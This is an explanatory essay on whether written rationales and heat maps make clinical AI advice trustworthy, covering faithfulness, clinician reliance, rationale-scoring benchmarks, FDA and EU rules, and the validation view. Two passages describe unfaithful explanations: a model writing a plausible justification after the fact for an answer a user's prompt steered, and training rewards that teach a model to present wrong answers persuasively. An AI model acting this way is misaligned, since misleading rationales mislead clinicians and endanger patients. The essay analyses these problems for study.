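# Whether good rationales make clinical AI trustworthy to use

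## Clinical AI rationales and what trustworthy use means

Clinical AI systems are computer programs that help doctors, nurses and pharmacists diagnose illness, predict its course or choose a treatment. Many now give a rationale for their advice, which may be written text or highlighted regions of a scan. Developers, evaluators and regulators often treat a good rationale as a sign that clinicians can safely use the advice. Whether they are right depends on what "good" and "safely" mean, and one invented case can introduce most of the definitions.

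### An invented case

The patient and the AI system below are fictional; the medicine is real. A 77-year-old woman with high blood pressure has just learned that she has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that lets clots form and so raises the risk of stroke. Her general practitioner (GP) asks an AI system with access to her notes whether she should take an anticoagulant, a drug that makes blood clot less readily. The system recommends starting apixaban, a common anticoagulant, today. Its rationale has four steps:

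1. Atrial fibrillation raises the risk of stroke about fivefold.
2. On the CHA₂DS₂-VA score, which the 2024 European guideline uses to estimate stroke risk, the patient has three points: two for being 75 or older and one for high blood pressure.
3. Two points or more mean high risk, and the guideline advises an anticoagulant, preferably a newer direct-acting one such as apixaban.
4. A high score on a bleeding-risk scale is no reason to withhold the drug.

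All four steps are correct. The points match those in *Spotlight on the 2024 ESC/EACTS management of atrial fibrillation guidelines*, and *Practical Recommendations for Anticoagulation in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation* (Johner and Gencer, 2026) confirms that European and American guidelines advise against using bleeding scores to decide whether to start treatment.

But ten days earlier another hospital treated this patient for a spontaneous subdural haematoma, a bleed between the brain and the skull that began without an injury. The discharge letter is in her notes, but the rationale does not mention it. Johner and Gencer list a past bleed inside the skull as a possible contraindication, and say that the risk of bleeding again is very high after a spontaneous subdural haematoma. The table in *Management of oral anticoagulant therapy after intracranial hemorrhage* shows that guidelines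 differ on when to restart anticoagulants after such bleeds. European cardiology guidance from 2020 recommends two to four weeks, and a European stroke statement from 2019 recommends four to eight. An American guideline from 2018 allows a restart after as little as 48 hours, but only after an assessment of the individual's risks, which the AI did not make. Starting apixaban today is therefore wrong, although the patient may well need it next month, since most contraindications to these drugs are relative or temporary.

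A rationale is coherent when its steps fit together and lead to the stated conclusion. This one is coherent because each premise comes before the step that needs it, and the text shows no sign of a gap. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) scores coherence separately from completeness, so the same text could earn high marks for coherence but only two out of five for completeness.

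Verifiability means a reader can check the rationale's claims against the patient record or a cited source. The GP could do that in a few minutes. The notes confirm the age and the blood pressure, and the guideline exists and contains the advice. But this check would not reveal the haematoma, because it covers only what the rationale mentions. Real tools have also failed in ways that a working citation would not expose. UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes tests of OpenEvidence, an AI search tool for clinicians. The tool made dosing errors for a heart drug and answered a question about managing miscarriage by summarising research that did not apply.

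Expert alignment, close to what researchers call plausibility, is agreement between a rationale and the reasoning clinicians give or approve for the same case. This agreement depends heavily on what the expert sees. A cardiologist who reads the four steps beside a one-line summary of the patient would probably approve them, since cardiologists reason that way. The same cardiologist reading the whole record would hesitate at the discharge letter. An expert rating therefore means little unless we know whether the rater read the summary or the whole record.

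The omission in the case is invented, but the type of failure is common. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, conclude that long AI-written answers fail more often by leaving things out than by making things up, though the clinical evidence for this is still early. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) introduced a benchmark of cases that primary-care doctors might send to a specialist. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) reports the benchmark's results for 20 language models and four clinical tools that search sources before answering. Recommendations carried a potential for severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. These figures reflect expert judgements of what could have happened, not counts of injured patients. In the benchmark, an omission is care that the system failed to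 recommend, whereas the GP's AI left out a fact and recommended a dangerous drug. A reader who checks only the claims in an answer will miss both kinds of omission.

### How a rationale comes about

A large language model takes all the text so far (the GP's question and whatever parts of the notes the software has supplied) and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. This process produces both the advice and the reasons for it. The reasons tend to sound like a cardiologist's because training has made the model good at continuing medical text the way such text usually continues. If the reasons come before the answer, as they often do in a chain of thought (step-by-step reasoning text that a model writes before or with its answer), the model computes its answer from text that includes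 them, so they may have shaped it. Reasons that come after the words "start apixaban" cannot have caused those words, although they may still describe what did.

A heat map on an image works differently from a written rationale. A network that reads chest X-rays turns the whole image into a score for, say, pneumonia. A further calculation estimates how much each region contributed to the score, and the heat map shows these estimates as colours over the image. The map doesn't explain why those regions matter. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat heat maps as claims about which parts of the input mattered most. Such claims can be tested directly by erasing the bright region, running the system again and seeing whether the output changes. A four-step clinical rationale makes many more claims at once, about the patient, about medicine and, by implication,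 about how the model arrived at its advice.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a rationale reports what actually produced the model's answer. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to keep it strictly separate from plausibility. They give the example of a system with an extra component that learns to explain decisions from human-written explanations. Its explanations may convince people, but nothing guarantees that they describe the decision process. Human raters can't judge faithfulness by reading a rationale, because they don't know how the model reached its answer. If they did, they wouldn't need the explanation. The 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* still calls measuring faithfulness an open problem, because nobody can observe the decision process directly and the indirect tests rest on different assumptions.

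In the invented case, the model could have produced the same four steps in different ways. Perhaps the software never passed the discharge letter to the model, which then worked from the risk score exactly as its rationale described. The rationale would then be faithful, but the advice would be just as wrong. Or perhaps the GP's question named apixaban, and the model followed that suggestion and produced a plausible argument for it.

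### What the clinician does with it

Use of clinical AI is trustworthy when clinicians and the AI together reach good decisions for patients, including when the AI is wrong. The clinician's part is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure appropriate reliance, distinguishes over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) from under-reliance (rejecting right advice).

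A GP who prescribes apixaban today over-relies on the AI. Suppose the next patient has the same age, blood pressure and heart rhythm but has never bled. If the GP, shaken by a near miss, ignores the same recommendation, that is under-reliance, and it leaves the patient at risk of a stroke. Johner and Gencer put the lifetime risk of stroke without an anticoagulant at about one in three for people with atrial fibrillation, and the drugs cut strokes and similar clots by at least two thirds. Both patients get the same rationale, so the GP needs information from outside it, in this case the discharge letter, to treat both correctly.

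*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, cites earlier evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. GPs expect to give anticoagulants to most older patients with atrial fibrillation, so they are less likely to check the AI's reasoning when it recommends these drugs.

Clinicians now encounter AI advice in ordinary work. The American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reports that 81% of surveyed physicians said they used AI in their practices in 2026, up from 38% in 2023. Fierce Healthcare's *AMA* reports that 39% use it to summarise research and standards of care. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes an October 2026 study of 950,000 American clinicians on OpenEvidence. The tool's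 monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Just over half of the queries concerned clinical decisions, especially treatment; diagnosis accounted for 13.9%.

The GP's question is therefore typical. Clinicians also often ask about fields other than their own. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language article on the same study, puts the share of such questions at 35% to 88%, depending on the specialty. The study did not measure whether the answers were right or how patients fared, and three of its authors work for the company. The article also reports the warning in an accompanying editorial that a citation does not guarantee that the source was read correctly or applies to the patient.

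### Trust and trustworthiness

Figures like these measure reliance, meaning that people consult the system and act on its advice. They are weaker evidence of trust, which is an attitude, and weaker still of trustworthiness, which is a property of the system and the way people use it. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and colleagues, 2020) ties both to a "contract", a stated thing that the system is supposed to do. A person trusts the system when they believe it can fulfil the contract and accept the risk that it may not. The system is trustworthy if it can in fact fulfil the contract, so trust and trustworthiness can each exist without the other.

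Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues argue that trust in an AI system is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. They propose testing this by measuring people's trust, making the system better or worse, and measuring trust again. If trust does not change, it was based on something else, such as an attractive interface.

Suppose an engineer cuts off the GP's system from all discharge letters. Its advice gets worse for patients who have recently bled, but its rationales remain fluent and still cite the guideline. If the GP's trust is based on the rationales, the GP will trust the system as much as before, so that trust was unwarranted even when the advice was right.

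Whether a system can be trusted also depends on where it is used. Kelly, in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, draws on work that says trust depends on how models, clinicians, workflows and institutional safeguards interact. A system that misses discharge letters might be safe enough on a ward where a pharmacist checks every new anticoagulant against the full record, but it would be dangerous in a clinic without that check.

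Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues describe two sources of warranted trust, using doctors as examples. A doctor who cites respectable studies for their claims earns intrinsic trust, which is based on the reasoning. One with a long history of correct diagnoses earns extrinsic trust, which is based on tested performance.

Intrinsic trust requires that the user understand the system's true reasoning process and that this process match the user's own idea of sound reasoning. An unfaithful rationale therefore cannot supply it, however well it reads. A faithful one may not help a clinician who is far outside their specialty and has no firm idea of what sound reasoning would look like there. Extrinsic trust requires a good test, with cases that resemble those the system will be used on. The GP could infer almost nothing about this patient from a high score on a test set in which nobody had recently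 bled. Kelly gives the two kinds of trust different roles in health care, with explanation getting clinicians to engage with a system and validation governing whether it goes into service.

Expert ratings of rationales are harder to classify. A cardiologist who personally inspects the system's reasoning is looking for grounds for intrinsic trust. A hospital that buys the system because cardiologists rated its rationales highly has only a test result, and Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues list expert opinion among the routes to extrinsic trust for non-experts. Like any test result, the rating must then predict how the system will perform in use.

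### Four questions of fact

Whether good rationales make clinical AI trustworthy to use comes down to four narrower questions.

1. Do good rationales accompany right answers?
2. Do they report what drove the answer?
3. Can clinicians use the sources they cite to catch errors?
4. Do clinicians decide better with them than without them?

How strongly a good rationale indicates a right answer depends on how often good rationales also accompany wrong ones. In a hypothetical example, an AI is right in 85% of cases and gives a good rationale for 90% of its right answers. If it also gives one for 80% of its wrong answers, seeing a good rationale should raise a reader's confidence in the answer from 85% to about 86%. If it gives one for only 20% of its wrong answers, confidence should rise to about 96%.

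Knowing what drove the AI's answer matters most when conditions change. A rationale gives some warning of where the system will fail next only if it describes the system's real process. Sources help only if clinicians open them, and only with errors that a source can expose. Average accuracy can mislead as a measure of whether rationales improve decisions. If clinicians who are right 70% of the time alone found the rationales so persuasive that they always followed an AI that is right 85% of the time, their accuracy would rise to 85%, but every one of the AI's errors would reach a patient.

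The answers can differ. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted content words more convincing and so make better decisions, even though neither kind of highlight would reveal anything about how the system worked. A faithful rationale can also fail to improve a decision. A perfectly faithful rationale from the GP's AI would show that it had considered only the stroke score, but a hurried GP who already agreed with the conclusion could still prescribe the apixaban.

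## The case for judging clinical AI by its reasoning

Most tests of medical AI count right answers. Many researchers think evaluators should also look at the reasons a system gives. They accept that accuracy matters, but argue that a right answer is weak evidence on its own and that clinicians cannot make good use of advice without knowing what supports it.

### What a right answer can hide

Around 1900, a horse named Clever Hans became a scientific sensation for apparently doing arithmetic. Hans could not count, but in about 90% of cases he picked up the right answer from the questioner's reactions. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use the horse's name for AI systems that are right for the wrong reason. One such system won an image-recognition competition partly by identifying horses from a copyright watermark on many of the horse photographs. Organisers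 and entrants overlooked the watermarks for years. The system's test score could not have revealed the problem, because the test photographs had watermarks too. A heat map of the parts of an image that influenced the system's answer can expose such a shortcut, in an extreme case from a single image.

Language models take shortcuts as well. In *MedCEG*, Mu, Gu and colleagues (2025) argue that training which rewards only the final answer encourages them. In their example, a model jumps to "chemical burn" or "thermal burn" without weighing the key pathology findings, and may still be right by coincidence. Even a model that guesses blindly among four options will be right a quarter of the time.

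A model can also get the final diagnosis right after reasoning poorly earlier in the case. Jiang and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Rao and colleagues tested 21 models on 29 standard cases, stage by stage. The models did best at the final diagnosis and management. They did worst early on, when they tended to settle on one diagnosis while several were still possible. A doctor deciding which tests to order needs help at that early stage, and a score for the final diagnosis does not measure how well a model performs there.

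### Combining two sets of facts

Clinicians often have information that a model lacks, and a rationale can help them work out how that information should change the model's conclusion. Suppose an AI system names heart failure as the most likely cause of a man's swollen ankles. His doctor knows that a private clinic, whose records do not reach the system, recently started him on amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug that often makes ankles swell. If the AI gives only the diagnosis, the doctor can't tell how far to discount it. The AI may have already accounted for the drug because it was mentioned elsewhere in the notes, in which case discounting the diagnosis would count the drug twice. If the AI gives the swelling and breathlessness at night as its reasons, the doctor can set the swelling aside and consider whether the breathlessness still suggests heart failure.

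*Critique of impure reason*, a review of how medical language models reason, argues that seeing a model's reasons helps clinicians resolve discrepancies between its suggestion and their own. Samek and Müller compare a supportive AI system to a radiologist, who writes a report explaining the findings rather than just sending back a diagnosis.

Medical supervisors also judge trainees by their reasoning, because a correct diagnosis alone is little guide to how a student will do with the next patient. Hearing the reasoning lets a supervisor check whether the student understood the case and correct specific mistakes. Advocates of reasoning-based evaluation argue that clinical AI should be held to at least the same standard.

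### How evaluators score a rationale

Medical educators have had to turn this practice into numbers. In 2015 Baker and colleagues published IDEA, a tool for scoring the reasoning in clinical notes, and Jiang and colleagues list its four parts:

- an interpretive summary, which condenses the case to the features that matter
- a differential diagnosis, which lists the conditions that could explain them
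- an explanation of the reasoning behind the leading diagnosis
- the alternatives, with reasons for thinking them less likely

IDEA is for diagnostic notes, but the invented atrial fibrillation case illustrates what such a structure can catch. The AI's four steps include nothing about the patient beyond what the stroke score needs, and no alternative to starting apixaban today. A rater could mark the rationale down for both omissions without knowing about the haematoma.

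A rubric is of little use unless different raters give the same note similar scores. Researchers usually measure this agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between notes rather than from raters or chance. In the original IDEA studies, the ICCs were 0.53 for reporting, 0.64 for diagnostic reasoning and 0.63 for decision-making. Because more than a third of the variation was noise, the scores suit feedback to trainees better than pass-or-fail decisions. In 2022 Schaye and colleagues revised the tool for hospital admission notes. Revised-IDEA kept the four parts and reached an ICC of 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.90). So raters can agree fairly well about reasoning written by people, but Jiang and colleagues caution that the tool's reliability on the output of language models is still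 unknown.

Benchmarks for AI models often replace the general rubric with reference reasoning for each case. MedR-Bench, which Qiu and colleagues introduced in 2025, compares a model's reasoning with reference reasoning from published case reports. It contains 1,453 cases (957 on diagnosis and 496 on treatment), many involving rare diseases. According to Jiang and colleagues, the steps that models wrote were mostly accurate, but models left out critical ones. The reference probably makes human reasoning look better than it was, since doctors write case reports after they know how the case turned out.

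Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, broke the reference into separate steps. Their benchmark, MedThink-Bench, has 500 difficult questions from ten public datasets. Two physicians independently wrote out the reasoning for each question, and a third settled disagreements. The score for one rationale is:

*score = expert steps the rationale supports ÷ all expert steps for that question*

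An LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output, receives the question, the whole rationale and one expert step at a time. For each step, it answers yes or no to whether the rationale supports it. A rationale that supports four of five steps gets 0.8, and a model's overall score is its average over the 500 questions.

Medical experts also scored the rationales by hand. The judge's scores had a correlation with theirs of 0.68 to 0.87, depending on which model wrote the rationales (1 would be a perfect correlation). The experts took about 62 hours, while the judge took 52 minutes and cost 80 cents. Rationale scoring appeals to developers in large part because the judge can match experts this closely and cheaply.

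This result, though, depends on giving the judge the experts' steps. When Zhou and colleagues had the judge decide for itself which steps a question required, the correlation fell to between 0.01 and 0.27. With no expert steps to compare the rationales against, the judge gave all twelve models high scores, from 0.82 to 0.91, where the experts' scores had ranged from 0.45 to 0.76. The scores also depend on which judge is used. Larger judges gave one model's rationales 0.52 to 0.55, while small ones gave the same rationales 0.70 to 0.89.

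Jiang and colleagues call the correlation with experts promising but not settled, because scores can correlate without agreeing. They cite an audit of 21 judge models in which raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than chance-corrected agreement.

The formula deducts nothing for false statements, so a rationale that supports all five expert steps and adds a dangerous sixth still gets full marks. It also gives every step the same weight. Jiang and colleagues describe a small study by Ismail and colleagues, with five scenarios and 184 criteria, in which models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of those critical to safety. An unweighted average would have hidden most of that difference.

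Good reasoning and accuracy did not always go together on MedThink-Bench. Experts scored the reasoning of Google's MedGemma-27B highest among the twelve models, all from 2025 or earlier, but it answered only 38% of the questions correctly. OpenAI's o3 scored lower on reasoning and had the highest accuracy, at 69%. Across the models, the experts' reasoning scores correlated only moderately with accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.44.

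Zhou and colleagues see this as a reason to distrust accuracy as a measure, because some wrong answers came with partly valid reasoning and some right answers came from flawed reasoning. That is a fair criticism of multiple-choice tests. But a patient receives the conclusion, and one missing step out of five can make it wrong. A model that covers three quarters of the experts' steps but picks the wrong answer six times in ten would be a poor adviser, though it may be a useful study aid.

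### Reasoning as a training target

Developers have started to train models on rationale quality as well as measuring it. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical-R1*, call their version clinical-objective relative policy optimisation (CRPO). For each exam question the model writes five answers, and each answer earns points as follows:

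- 10 points if the chosen option is correct
- 1 point if the text has the required format, which separates the conclusion from the diagnostic reasoning and, within the reasoning, first impressions from analysis
- 0.5 points more if the conclusion refers back to the reasoning
- up to 0.5 points for staying on task, for example by not drifting into another language

An answer can earn at most 12 points, mostly for accuracy, but the program rescales the points before using them. It subtracts the average of the five answers and divides by their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are. Suppose four answers earn 12 points and the fifth is well formatted but wrong, which earns 2. The average is 10 and the standard deviation is 4, so the good answers get +0.5 each and the wrong one gets −2. Now suppose all five are correct, but one ignores the format and earns 10.5. The average is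 11.7 and the standard deviation is 0.6, so the scores are again +0.5 and −2. The model gets as strong a push away from bad formatting as it would from a wrong answer. Once it reliably answers a question correctly, it can learn only about form from that question.

None of these points depends on whether the reasoning is medically true. Even so, CRPO worked better than training on accuracy and general format alone. Starting from the same small model, it scored 58.1% against 48.9% on one exam set and 53.1% against 51.1% on another. On the first set, LLM judges also counted more than twice as many links between patient findings and medical inferences (5.5 per answer, against 2.3). Unsupported claims fell from 0.81 to 0.66 per answer, though the original model made only 0.40 before any of this training. Gu and colleagues say their method improves "faithfulness", by which they mean accurate and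 relevant medical claims. They did not test whether the rationale reflects how the model reached its answer.

Mu and colleagues reward a rationale's content as well as its form. They turn a reference rationale into a graph of clinical concepts and the relations between them, then prune it to the chain that leads to the diagnosis. The model is rewarded for mentioning the concepts, linking them correctly and joining the links into an unbroken chain. This training step raised average accuracy on three benchmarks from 55.6% to 58.6%. Mu and colleagues used reference rationales generated by another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and kept those that ended in the right answer. This filter would therefore let through the lucky or shortcut reasoning they set out to eliminate.

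These results support the view, since attention to reasoning improved answers. They also make rationales harder to use as evidence. CRPO gives a wrong answer 2 points if it is well presented and at most 0.5 if not, so the training also teaches the model to present its errors well.

### Reviewable reasons in law

In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends partly on whether a clinician can review its reasons. If it does count, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it and can require clearance or approval before a company sells it. Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device in the 21st Century Cures Act, which became law on 13 December 2016 (FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, 2026). The FDA's current interpretation of the exclusion is in guidance dated 29 January 2026, which replaced a version issued earlier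 that month.

Software must meet four criteria to be exempt from device regulation. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information, such as test results and clinical guidelines. It must support a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it. Finally, its developer must intend it to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

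The FDA uses "basis" to mean more than the reasons the model gives. It recommends that developers identify the software's users, patients and inputs, explain in plain language how the algorithm works, and describe the data and validation studies behind it. The output should also show what is unknown about the patient. In one of the FDA's examples, software suggests treatments for kidney failure, shows how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria, and flags expected information missing from the record. The FDA also wants recommendations to rest on inputs that "do not omit material information". The invented AI would have failed this test if it never received the discharge letter.

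Software for urgent decisions does not qualify for the exemption from device regulation, because a clinician is unlikely to have time for an independent review. The FDA cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. According to the National Law Review, the 2026 guidance adds time pressure and the level of automation to the test for independent review. Software that analyzes scans is still a device, even if its heat maps are clear.

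The clinician's chance to check the reasons replaces the regulator's check on the product for software that qualifies, which places a great deal of confidence in reviewable reasons. Yet the criterion concerns what the developer intends and what a clinician could do. The guidance is not binding and mentions usability testing only as something developers may need "in some cases", so a product can qualify without evidence that clinicians catch its errors.

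The European Union requires regulated AI systems to be transparent, rather than exempting transparent systems from regulation. *Article 13* of the EU AI Act requires developers to make high-risk AI transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. In July 2026 the European Union postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss, lists medical devices among the products with the later date.

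Some existing devices may not have to comply until later. According to another law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a type of system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act, which applies from 2 August 2026, lets people ask the deployer of a high-risk AI system to explain a decision based on its output if they believe the decision significantly harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers only uses listed in Annex III, so it excludes AI that is high-risk only as a medical device. Even for the listed uses, it is doubtful that the right has force yet, because the rules that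 classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

### A rationale as report and as argument

Article 86 gives people an account of how a decision came about, while the FDA's criterion is mainly about whether a clinician can check the support for a recommendation. A rationale can serve either purpose. It can be a report of what led the model to its answer, or an argument whose premises and steps a reader can check wherever they came from.

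The main objection to judging AI by its reasoning is that IDEA, Revised-IDEA and similar scoring tools are based on an assumption, noted by Jiang and colleagues, that people's words are a meaningful account of their thinking. This assumption is imperfect even for trainees, who can reach a diagnosis by instinct and then write down textbook reasons, but a supervisor can question a trainee and watch them with other patients. The assumption is much weaker for a language model, because training can produce expert-sounding text whether or not it describes how the model reached its answer. In one study that Jiang and colleagues cite, deleting a single step of a model's reasoning usually left its answer unchanged.

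Defenders can reply that none of this matters if the argument is good. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing how its author thought of it. A pharmacist's warning that two drugs interact is equally useful whether it came from memory, a textbook or a computer. On this view, the GP in the invented case doesn't need to know how the AI reached its advice, only whether the points support it and the guideline applies. Jiang and colleagues similarly define their target as "expressed" clinical reasoning, meaning the reasoning a response shows, whatever process produced it.

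The reply is good, but accepting it means giving up part of the original case. The heat map revealed the watermark because it showed what drove the system's output. If the system had instead written that the animal had a mane, hooves and a long face, the description could have been entirely true and the watermark would have stayed hidden. Anyone who treats rationales purely as arguments can no longer claim that they expose shortcuts of this kind, though rationales can still expose bad logic and false premises.

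The comparison with trainees also becomes weaker. Supervisors listen to a student's reasoning partly to predict how the student will handle the next patient, which they can do because the reasoning reflects how the student thinks. A sound argument from an AI supports only its conclusion about the current patient. To predict how the system will do with other patients, a hospital would need to test whether its good arguments go with good advice across many cases.

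The argument for combining two sets of facts holds up better. A doctor who knows about the amlodipine can weigh swelling and breathlessness as evidence of heart failure even if the model never used them that way. But the doctor can no longer infer that the model overlooked the drug, so they still risk counting it twice.

Defenders must also concede that an argument cannot reveal what it leaves out. A clinical argument differs from a valid mathematical proof in that a further fact can overturn it even when all its premises are true. The AI's four steps are good reasoning about most patients with atrial fibrillation, but the haematoma undermines their conclusion without making any of them false.

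Scoring tools can detect omissions when experts have already listed what a rationale should contain, as they did for MedThink-Bench, but nobody has written such a list for the patient in the GP's surgery. A required section on alternatives might lead the model to list what could make the drug unsafe, and a missing-data flag would help if the software were set up to check for a letter from the other hospital. If neither safeguard works, the GP has to find the haematoma without a prompt from the software.

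## The case for judging clinical AI by tested results

Doctors often prescribe drugs without knowing how they work, because trials have shown that they do. Some philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists think hospitals should treat clinical AI the same way. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls this the Validation View, on which clinicians are justified in using an AI system's output if the system has passed the kind of tests that drugs and devices must pass. Clinicians then don't need an explanation of the output, and even a good explanation can't replace the tests. In the apixaban case, people who hold this view would care less about the four steps than about how patients fare when GPs use the system and about whether anyone has tested it on patients who recently bled.

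### London's argument

The philosopher Alex John London made an influential case for this view in 2019. London accepts that some experts should be able to explain their decisions. A structural engineer who chooses a beam can justify the choice from a well-tested mathematical model of loads and materials. Medicine, London argues, is different:

1. An explanation of a recommendation is only as good as the causal knowledge behind it.
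2. In medicine that knowledge is patchy, and doctors often learn that a treatment works long before anyone learns why.
3. Plausible theories have repeatedly led doctors to harm patients, until trials exposed the mistake.
4. Careful testing is therefore a better guide than a theory about why something should work.
5. Doctors' own judgements often rest on associations that they cannot fully put into words, so an opaque AI system is not a radical departure from normal practice.
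6. Choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to explain means more missed diagnoses and more unnecessary tests.

London concludes that where causal knowledge is lacking, nobody should rank explainability above accuracy. Hospitals should test each system for a specific task and use it only for that task.

London cites aspirin and lithium as examples of drugs that worked before anyone could explain how. Doctors gave aspirin for pain for most of a century without knowing its mechanism, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being sure why it works. Theories about how a drug will work also often fail. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach the last stage of trials fail there.

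One theory that did harm was that beta-carotene supplements could prevent lung cancer. By the 1980s, studies had found less lung cancer among people who ate plenty of fruit and vegetables containing beta-carotene. There was also a plausible mechanism, since beta-carotene is an antioxidant and might protect cells from the damage that smoking causes. A panel of experts in 1985 would probably have rated this rationale highly. The Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial then enrolled 18,314 Americans at high risk of lung cancer from smoking or work with asbestos. Some took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A every day, and the others took a placebo. The researchers stopped the trial in January 1996, 21 months early, because the people on supplements were getting lung cancer 28% more often and dying 17% more often than those on the placebo.

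The example is good evidence that trial results should take precedence over theories, but weaker evidence that theories are dispensable, because researchers can't run a trial of everything and usually use theory to decide what to test. The comparison with drugs is also imperfect, because a tablet contains the same chemical in every hospital, whereas an AI system's advice depends on which records it receives, and the effect of that advice depends on what the clinician does next.

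London also addresses a case that critics often cite. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than simpler models but rated people with asthma as lower risk than other patients. People with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the score to decide whom to send home would have put these patients in danger. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the weight given to asthma and correct it.

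London replies that the network correctly predicted who dies under normal care, and that the mistake would be to use it for anything else. He is right, but someone has to notice that deciding whom to admit is a different task. The network would have scored well in a test on past records. A trial in which it decided admissions could have revealed the problem, but only by putting patients with asthma at risk. Inspecting the model could reveal the problem without that risk.

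### What explanations add

Even if explanations would be useful, current methods may not provide them. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that these methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. Holm describes one of the problems, the interpretability gap. A heat map doesn't show why a region matters, so clinicians have to supply the reason themselves. Because people tend to confirm what they already believe, clinicians will probably assume that the system highlighted the region for the same reason they would have.

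Ghassemi and colleagues want "thorough and rigorous validation" in as many different populations as possible, with evidence that patients do better and marginalised groups are not disadvantaged. They still think explanations can help developers. Heat maps from thousands of images could help an engineer find shortcuts like the horse watermark, even if no doctor should rely on a single heat map to treat a patient.

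In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues distinguish between interpretable and "explainable" models, which people often confuse. An interpretable model is simple enough to follow, such as a short list of factors with a weight for each. An explainable model is still opaque, but comes with a second, simpler model that imitates its outputs. The imitation can't be perfect, or the simpler model could replace the original. The reasons it gives may therefore not be the ones that produced the prediction, and a doctor who reads them gains what Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding".

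They think such explanations also have drawbacks. Changing a few pixels in a scan can produce a very different explanation, for no reason that even an expert could identify. After the system makes a mistake, an explanation that only approximates how it works can mislead investigators. And if regulators allowed only systems that a simple model can imitate well, they might exclude the most accurate ones for reading images or genetic sequences.

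Some of this criticism doesn't apply to a language model that writes its own rationale, because it doesn't need a second model. Holm points out that text can also narrow the interpretability gap by naming the feature that supposedly mattered. But the main worry is still that the named feature may not be the one that produced the answer.

Holm defends approximate explanations by comparing them to the ideal gas law. The law falsely treats molecules as points that don't attract one another, yet it explains why a sealed can may burst in a fire. An explanation of an AI system could likewise be genuine but inaccurate in detail. However, scientists accept the gas law because experiments established where it works. Holm accepts that explanations of AI have to meet a similar standard, so even this defence depends on testing.

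### Reliability as a reason for trust

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, ask what could justify a doctor in believing an opaque system, such as a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that having a second program explain how the first one reached a dose only moves the problem. The doctor then needs a reason to believe the second program, which may be just as opaque and may ignore variables that mattered.

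Their alternative is computational reliabilism, the view that people are justified in believing a system's results if a reliable process produced them. The definition is meant to exclude luck. Two programs might both have given the right dose for the last ten patients, one because it is reliable and the other by chance, but the reliable one is more likely to be right about the eleventh. Four kinds of evidence help to tell them apart:

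- verification and validation, which compare the program's results with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result depends on some quirk of the model
- the program's history of successes and failures in use
- the judgement of experts

Durán and Jongsma also suggest transparency as an indicator of reliability. This fits poorly with their claim that reliability doesn't require transparency, but it allows explanations to count as one piece of evidence among several.

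They also say that a justified belief does not by itself justify an action. For example, a reliable program might detect a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups believe the program and are trying to be safe. What they should do depends on how they weigh the risk of sepsis against the risk of side effects, and knowing how accurate the program is does not settle that.

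### Why exam scores are not enough

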